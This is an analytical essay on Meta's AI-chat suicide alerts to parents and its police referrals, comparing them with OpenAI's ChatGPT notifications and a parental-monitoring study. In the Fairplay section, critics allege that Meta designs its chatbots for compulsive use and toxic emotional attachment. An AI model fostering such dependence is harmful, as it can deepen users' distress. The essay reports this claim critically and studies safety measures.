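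In an April 2022 update to *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020), Instagram's head announced that the software had begun sending posts it found in the UK to human reviewers, as it already did everywhere else outside the EU. The change followed talks with the British health department and data protection regulator.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets companies use personal data to protect someone's life. But it has stricter rules for health data, and a program that scans everyone's writing for suicidal thoughts arguably creates health data about many people who are in no danger. A regulator could accept a call to emergency services to save one person and still object to the scanning that led to it.

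A ban on sending flagged material to reviewers would affect chats much more than posts. A friend can still report a worrying post if software can't send it to a reviewer, but nobody else sees a private chat, so reviewers would never learn of it without the software. The AI chat alerts need the same flagging and review, and Meta has promised them worldwide by the end of 2026. Either Meta has resolved the EU problem since 2022, or it will have to do so before it can offer the alerts there.

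### Why a private chat is harder to act on

Meta's system for posts relies heavily on other people. Facebook (2018) called friends' reports and comments on a post "the strongest signal we have" that someone is at risk. Comments also helped the company judge urgency. Friends tended to ask where the person was, or whether anyone had heard from them, when the person was in imminent danger. On less urgent posts, they were more likely to write that the person could call any time. A chat with Meta AI has no comments from friends, so a reviewer has only the user's messages and the chatbot's replies.

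On the other hand, a conversation may contain far more text than a post, and the chatbot can ask direct questions. People also have less reason to exaggerate to a chatbot than in a post, because they have no audience. Srivastava describes a college student in Uttar Pradesh who told police she had posted a worrying video only to get views. Chatbot users may still be writing fiction or testing how the chatbot reacts.

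Finding the person may be the bigger problem. In October 2025, Meta alerted the Uttar Pradesh police to a video by a 19-year-old. An officer reached the village within 16 minutes, but the location was vague and the young man's phone number was in someone else's name. The officer showed the video to villagers, and the village head helped identify the house. Police with only a chat transcript would have no picture of the person to show neighbours, and reading them a private conversation would be inappropriate.

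Meta hasn't said what it would share from a chat. Responders might need to know that someone had described a plan for that night, but not what they had told the chatbot about a divorce or an illness. A short summary would protect privacy better than the transcript, but responders would have to rely more on the reviewer's judgment.

### What happens when responders arrive

The cases from Uttar Pradesh show how a referral can save a life. In June 2026 the police in Meerut reached a 25-year-old within eight minutes, NDTV reported. He was in critical condition but improved after the officers and his family took him to hospital. The 22-year-old whose video prompted the late-night email also survived. Police traced him within five minutes and found him at home with his parents, who did not know anything was wrong.

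The officer in charge of that visit had no standard counselling procedure to follow. He asked the young man why he wanted to die, told him about cricketers who had struggled early in their careers, and advised the parents not to scold him. He also gently warned the young man about legal consequences, which could easily frighten someone out of asking for help again. Other officers told Srivastava that they had learned from experience how to talk to suicidal people.

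Follow-up also varied. After one visit, police checked on a 21-year-old woman the next day and quietly kept watch afterwards. But a senior officer asked what would happen if someone tried again a month later, and the force was still discussing a plan for phone counsellors. Samir Parikh, a psychiatrist who has worked with Meta in India, compared the visits to first aid. He argued that they can steady someone in a crisis, but that the person then has to be able to reach expert care.

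False alarms are hard on the people involved. Officers looking for the college student went door to door with her photograph, afraid they were already too late. She denied being suicidal, and they counselled her for more than an hour. By then her neighbours had presumably learned why the police were looking for her.

These accounts come mostly from the police, who are more likely to remember and publicise their successes. The head of the force's social media centre said that so far nobody had died before officers arrived. If that is right, the police respond very quickly, but it may also mean that many of the people Meta refers are not about to die.

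In the United States, critics worry more about the police themselves. A commentary in the magazine Reason argues that officers responding to mental health crises have repeatedly hurt or killed people they were supposed to help. It adds that officers on such a visit won't ignore other offences they come across, such as drug possession. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't estimate how often this happens, so it can't show whether the average visit does more good than harm. Meta's figure of 19,000 referrals doesn't capture the danger either, because a wellness check in which an officer injured someone would still count as a referral.

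The risk must also depend heavily on who responds, because a visit from a mental health worker is very different from one by armed police. Meta operates in too many places to promise the same response everywhere, and the reviewer who makes the referral may not know who will be sent.

### The case for and against automatic referral

The best argument for referrals is that a person at risk may have told only the chatbot. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reports on Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Parental alerts could not have covered her because she was an adult. A company that learns of such a danger and only repeats a helpline number would have trouble defending that response, especially if it already calls the police about public posts.

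But people in that situation may talk to a chatbot because it won't call anyone. Some will stop confiding in it if they learn it might send the police. Rottenberg's case is compatible with both arguments, since a referral might have saved her, but the prospect of one might also have led her to tell nobody.

The number of referrals is another worry. OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal intent. If Meta AI had similar numbers and Meta referred one in a hundred of those people, it would make 12,000 referrals a week, compared with about 19,000 in all of 2025. Emergency services would struggle to handle that many, and every mistaken referral would take responders away from someone else. Meta will therefore have to set a much higher threshold for contacting emergency services than for alerting parents, and accept that it will miss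 some people who are in danger.

Law professor Ryan Calo suggested in NPR's *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) that this kind of monitoring might be justified if it is reliable, if intervening is unlikely to cause further harm, and if the harm it prevents is serious enough. Suicide clearly meets the last condition, but Meta has published too little about its existing referrals for outsiders to check the other two.

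The case for referral is reasonable when someone describes a plan to die within hours and a trained reviewer believes them, because waiting could be fatal. It is much weaker when the timing is vague or the intent is unclear. The chatbot could then offer to connect the person with a crisis counsellor, who can ask questions and call an ambulance if necessary. Meta could also ask responders what they found at each visit and publish the results before it extends referrals to private chats. With 19,000 referrals in a year, even a modest sample would show how often the person was in danger and whether anyone got hurt.

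## Whether alerting parents helps

Nobody has published evidence on whether Meta's AI chat alerts help teenagers. Meta hasn't said how many alerts it has sent, what share were mistaken, what parents did next or how the teenagers fared. It promised at launch to keep monitoring the alerts, so it probably has some of this information. As of early December, no reporter or researcher appears to have published a test of the alerts either.

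The closest evidence comes from a phone app that sends parents similar warnings and from OpenAI's notifications for ChatGPT. Many parents learned something new from the app's alerts, and most of those surveyed responded kindly. But nobody has shown that fewer teenagers hurt themselves as a result, and testers found that ChatGPT's alerts often came late or not at all.

### What parents don't know

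Many teenagers never tell a parent that they are suicidal. In *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, Burke, Bettis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 35% to 43% of young people with a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts had never told their parents. Teenagers confide in friends more often than in adults. When researchers ask both a parent and a child about the child's problems, the parent usually reports fewer.

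About 20% of American high school students say they have seriously considered suicide. If the same share of them, 35% to 43%, kept it from their parents, that would be 7% to 9% of all students, or about two in a class of 25.

A parent who knows a teenager may be at risk can do things a chatbot can't. Teenagers usually depend on their parents to find a therapist, take them to appointments and pay for treatment. A parent can also stay with a child through a bad night and lock away anything dangerous in the house. There is good evidence that restricting access to lethal means reduces suicide in general, and promising evidence that it works for young people.

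Burke and colleagues also cite research linking closer parental monitoring to lower risk. In a study of over 6,000 young people, closer monitoring predicted less self-harm. In a US survey of over 17,000 high school students, those who reported high levels of monitoring reported fewer suicide attempts. This research is weaker support for alerts because it concerns parents' oversight in general. Also, teenagers who get on well with their parents may tell them more and be at lower risk to begin with.

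Supporters of Meta's earlier alerts, which covered searches rather than AI chats, made a similar case. Sameer Hinduja, co-director of the Cyberbullying Research Center, said in Meta's February announcement that enabling a parent to step in "can be extremely important". His centre also worked with Meta on its conversation starters for parents, so he isn't fully independent. Vicki Shotbolt, who runs the British organisation Parent Zone, said the alerts should give parents "greater peace of mind".

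Hinduja's argument seems at least as strong for chats, since a conversation usually reveals more than a few search terms. Shotbolt's is riskier, because a parent who gets no alert may conclude that all is well, when the system may have missed something or the teenager may be using another chatbot. Torney and Radesky raised this worry about OpenAI's notifications in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, warning that parents could get a false sense of safety if alerts are too slow or too often missing.

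### What parents did after a similar alert

Burke and colleagues surveyed American parents who paid for MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's text messages, social media and web browsing and warns the parent about signs of suicide risk. Between December 2022 and June 2023 they recruited parents who had just received such an alert. The final sample was 217 parents who were at least a little worried after reading the alert.

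For 32% of the parents, the alert was the first they knew of any risk of suicide or self-harm. That share is high given that about three-quarters of the children had already had mental health treatment. Parents of teenagers with no such history might be surprised even more often.

About 70% of the parents looked at the alert within five minutes of receiving it. If parents who get Meta's alerts are as quick, most of the delay will come from Meta's own review.

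| What parents did after the alert | Share of parents |
|---|---|
| Asked directly about suicidal thoughts | 76% |
| Asked directly about self-harm | 74% |
| Limited the time their child spent alone | Nearly half |
| Restricted access to potentially lethal items at home | About a third |
| Limited the child's use of a phone or other device | Nearly a third |
| Limited the child's time with friends | Just under 10% |

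The most common responses were gentle, such as telling the child they loved them and talking to learn more. Few parents punished their child or ignored the alert, and few called 911 or went to an emergency room.

Still, about a quarter of these worried parents didn't ask about suicidal thoughts. Some parents believe that asking could put the idea into a child's head, a belief that Burke and colleagues call mistaken. About two-thirds didn't restrict access to dangerous items, although some may have already done so after an earlier alert. The parents had received an average of 15 alerts each since subscribing.

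Taking away a teenager's phone may sometimes keep them safe, but they may see it as a punishment for being suicidal and say less next time. It could also cut them off from the friends they are most likely to confide in.

About 62% of parents said the alert had a positive effect on their relationship with their child overall, and 35% said it had no effect, which leaves only a few who thought the relationship had got worse. But about a quarter said the alert had damaged their child's trust in them. The researchers didn't ask the children, and more than half of the parents started the survey on the day they saw the alert, so those parents had little time to notice any lasting change.

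The study can't show whether alerts prevent self-harm or suicide, because it had no comparison group and didn't follow the families over time. The sample was also unusual. Parents had chosen to pay for monitoring, 84% were women, and more than half had a history of suicidal thoughts themselves.

The biggest gap for judging Meta's alerts is the effect of false alarms. The researchers excluded 73 of the 290 parents who completed most of the survey because the alert hadn't worried them at all. That was reasonable in a study of how parents respond to apparent risk, but it removed the families who could have shown how false alarms affect them.

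Mistakes may also have different effects on Meta's system. Burke and colleagues note that an MMGuardian parent may quickly realise that an alert was about slang or somebody else's child, which suggests that parents can check what triggered it. Meta doesn't show parents the chat, so a mistake that an MMGuardian parent could quickly dismiss may lead to a frightening conversation. But Meta has a person check each chat before sending an alert, and the alert reveals less of what the teenager wrote, which may do less damage to trust.

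The invented example in the section on flagging gives a rough idea of the trade-off. In it, cautious reviewers sent 1,764 alerts about teenagers at risk and 2,994 false ones. If 32% of the parents of the teenagers at risk hadn't known, about 560 would learn of the danger, with roughly five false alerts for each of them. I would accept that ratio if a false alert usually led to an awkward but loving talk, but not if it often left a teenager unwilling to talk again. Burke and colleagues list this among the questions that researchers still have to answer.

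### Whether teenagers will hide more

Alerts could discourage teenagers from telling anyone. In the research that Burke and colleagues review, young people kept quiet because they feared worrying their parents or ending up in hospital. Many who did tell a parent said it had gone badly. A dismissive or unhelpful reaction may increase the risk of suicide and make the teenager less likely to speak up again.

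These findings come from young people, and they fit poorly with the MMGuardian parents' positive reports about their relationships. Parents may overestimate how well such conversations go. An alert also takes away the teenager's choice of whether and when to tell a parent.

Burke and colleagues suggest that trust may suffer most when a child didn't know how closely an app was monitoring them. Meta does better on this point, because teenagers have to accept supervision and Meta tells them about the alerts. But a teenager who knows about the alerts also has a reason to say less to the chatbot. Keeping the alerts secret might identify more teenagers at risk at first, but the first alert in a family would reveal them, probably while the teenager was in crisis.

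Some homes are also unsafe, and a teenager may be suicidal because of the parent who would get the alert. Meta hasn't described any exception for such cases, so it is unclear whether a reviewer who reads about abuse can withhold the alert or contact someone else. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, discussed OpenAI's alerts about eating disorders in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. She said that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the illness, but she still favoured the alerts because one of the most effective treatments for teenagers with eating disorders involves the family.

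The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, was much more critical of Meta's search alerts. Molly Russell's family founded it after she died by suicide at 14, having viewed self-harm and suicide content on Instagram and other platforms. The charity's chief executive, Andy Burrows, warned that "forced disclosures could do more harm than good", according to KBC's *Instagram to alert parents if teens search for self-harm and suicide content*. He agreed that every parent would want to know, but expected the alerts to leave parents "panicked and ill-prepared" for the conversations that follow.

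The MMGuardian survey only partly supports the fear that alerts will make parents panic. On average, parents rated their nervousness at 2.05 and their sadness at 1.69 on a scale from 0 to 4. They most strongly endorsed the thought "We'll get through this", at 2.92, followed by "I am responsible", at 2.5. But most of these parents already knew about the risk and had received alerts before. A parent who has never considered the possibility could react much more strongly.

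The evidence better supports Burrows's claim that parents are unprepared. Some parents didn't ask about suicidal thoughts, and about a quarter of parents who shared childcare reported poor communication about the child's risk. Meta allows only one supervising parent per teenager, so that parent has to decide how to tell the other while still taking in the news.

Meta responds to such criticism by saying that it sends expert resources with each alert and tries to avoid unnecessary alerts. It wrote that experts agreed it had found the right starting point for the search alerts. Good resources could help an unprepared parent, but they do little for a teenager who is afraid of that parent. Meta did not address unsafe homes, or the possibility that teenagers will stop confiding in the chatbot, in either of its announcements.

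### OpenAI's notifications in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched the most similar system in September 2025. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes roughly these steps:

1. A parent or teenager sends an invitation to link accounts, and the other accepts it.
2. OpenAI's software looks for prompts that suggest a serious risk of self-harm.
3. A small team of trained reviewers checks for signs of acute distress.
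4. If they find such signs, OpenAI notifies the parent by text, email or push notification and includes links to support.

As with Meta's alerts, the parent can't read the conversation, and the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI tells the parent if that happens. The main difference is that OpenAI instructs its reviewers to look for acute distress, while Meta instructs its reviewers to send an alert even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Meta may therefore send more alerts for the same conversations, although OpenAI also accepts some false alarms, arguing in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that alerting a parent is better than staying silent.

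When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's parental controls in 2025, parents could expect a notification within hours, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death*. By August 2026, the company aimed to notify parents within an hour of the prompt, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget. Jonas said full-time employees reviewed all flagged content first. Josh Golin of Fairplay doubted that OpenAI had hired enough people to do this thoroughly, and asked how many chats they reviewed each day and how long they spent on each.

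OpenAI's policy on the police has also changed. Shortly before it launched the parent notifications, LAist reported that the company didn't refer self-harm cases to law enforcement because ChatGPT conversations were so private. At launch, OpenAI said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if someone's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. Its current help page for parents doesn't describe such a step. Calling the police only when a parent can't be reached would avoid some unnecessary visits, but it could delay help if the parent doesn't answer.

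Common Sense Media has tested the notifications several times. Engadget reported the results of the November 2025 test, and Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers the later ones. In the 2026 tests, psychiatrists decided in advance which of the standard prompts called for crisis resources.

| Test | What testers did | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Sent explicit messages about suicide and self-harm | After 24 to more than 48 hours, and sometimes none |
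| July to August 2026 | Sent 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of which called for crisis resources | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure |
| August to September 2026 | Sent 450 prompts, 251 of which called for crisis resources | Two, each within an hour of testing on the topic |
| More than a dozen new accounts, 2026 | Held conversations of up to an hour with explicit disclosures | None |

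Nobody would want a separate alert for each of hundreds of prompts. The more worrying result is that no parent account received anything when the testers played four fictional teenagers in crisis, two of them with eating disorders. The testers had linked every account to a parent's beforehand and made the danger explicit within the first few exchanges.

Common Sense Media concluded that ChatGPT's notifications seem to depend more on an account's history of worrying conversations than on how serious a single conversation is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework might not trigger an alert the first time they mention suicide. That would be a serious flaw, because a parent is least likely to know in that case.

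OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before notifications work, and then added this to a help article. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others for longer. Common Sense Media stood by its interpretation and didn't report how many accounts fell into each group.

The tests don't show whether account history is the cause. The new accounts were on the free tier, while the accounts that produced alerts were paid, so the tier could also explain the difference. Reviewers may also have seen some of the scripted conversations and judged that they weren't genuine. Whatever the reason, parents of teenagers with new accounts can't rely on getting an alert.

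The two alerts from August and September didn't give the time of the conversation, which Common Sense Media said made them hard to act on. It compared ChatGPT unfavourably with mental health apps for teenagers, where similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

OpenAI also promised human review and expert involvement, and its notifications still missed explicit disclosures. This evidence doesn't show that Meta's alerts fail in the same way, but outsiders could run the same test on Meta with a few supervised accounts. The test would measure how often the system misses explicit disclosures and how long alerts take to arrive, but not how often alerts are false in ordinary use.

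Schools already use software that scans pupils' writing on school devices for signs of suicide risk, but it is of limited use as a comparison. Burke and colleagues knew of no such system that outside researchers had validated in a peer-reviewed study, and they said the same of MMGuardian and other phone apps. Schools and parents are therefore acting on alerts without independent figures for how many are false or how many at-risk pupils the software misses.

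### Fairplay's objection

Fairplay argues that Meta should fix its chatbots first. Brendan Bouffard, the group's attorney, said that if Meta truly wanted to reduce suicide risk, it would stop designing Meta AI and its characters to "maximize engagement through compulsive use and toxic emotional attachment". On this view, a chatbot that acts like a devoted friend keeps teenagers talking and can deepen their distress before their parents receive an alert.

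Bouffard also called the announcement another attempt to get good publicity after a scandal, referring to the sexual roleplay that Meta had allowed between teenagers and its characters. Fairplay wants a law that requires chatbots to be safe by design and holds Meta accountable when children come to harm. It worked with members of Congress Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar on a bill, the People-First Chatbot Act.

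Golin had raised a related objection to the search alerts in February. According to Ortutay, he said that all children deserve protection, whether or not their parents use supervision, and that a product that is safe only with parental intervention shouldn't be marketed to teenagers.

The claim about engagement is harder to assess. Fairplay's statement gives no evidence that Meta AI makes teenagers suicidal, and teenagers can no longer use the characters. But design clearly matters, because in the SAFE-Teen tests Meta's newer model did far better on emotional dependence and romance when researchers told it to behave appropriately for teenagers.

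Meta could make its chatbot safer and also alert parents. The alerts could still help, because many teenagers become suicidal for reasons unrelated to chatbots, such as bullying or depression, and their parents may not know. Fairplay's objection is most convincing as a warning that Meta or lawmakers might treat the alerts as a substitute for a safer chatbot.

Fairplay's finding that two-thirds of the Teen Account safety tools were ineffective or missing comes from its report "Teen Accounts, Broken Promises". Molly Rose Foundation's *MRF Newsletter September 2025* (2025) describes what appears to be the same report. Testers used their own accounts to check whether Instagram's protections worked. They found that Teen Accounts could exchange grossly offensive messages without the interventions Meta had promised, and that Instagram recommended videos of children as young as six to test accounts.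 This method is good at finding protections that don't work, but it can't show how often ordinary teenagers encounter them.

In a report cited by Engadget, the Cybersafety Research Center found similar problems on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It tested 86 safety features, and 51 of them (59%) either didn't work as described or were difficult to use. The 59% includes features that are hard to use but may still work for a determined parent.

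### What would make an alert useful

John Ackerman, the clinical expert quoted in The Next Web, wanted alerts to be easy to use and to lead to real action. The MMGuardian survey suggests which actions Meta should encourage. Most parents already tell their child they love them, so they may need little help with that. More of them need to hear that asking directly about suicide is safe, and that they should lock away dangerous items even if the conversation goes well. An alert could start with those two points, rather than general advice about teenagers and technology, and then explain how to find care. Burke and colleagues think detailed, evidence-based guidance like this could be especially valuable to parents who are just learning of the risk.

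Discussing OpenAI's alerts, Golin said companies should try such features with a small group first and check "whether that's leading to better outcomes overall for the teen", as well as whether the system flags the right chats. The same test would suit Meta's alerts, but Meta has already launched them in four countries, so it is too late for a small trial there.

Meta could compare versions of the alert by sending one to every parent and randomly varying the advice. This would avoid withholding alerts from some families, which would be hard to defend when Meta believes a child may be in danger. A few months later, Meta could ask the families whether the teenager had received care and whether the home was safer. The teenagers would need to answer separately from their parents. The survey would also have to include families who got a false alarm, to find out whether those teenagers would still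 tell a parent if they later became suicidal.
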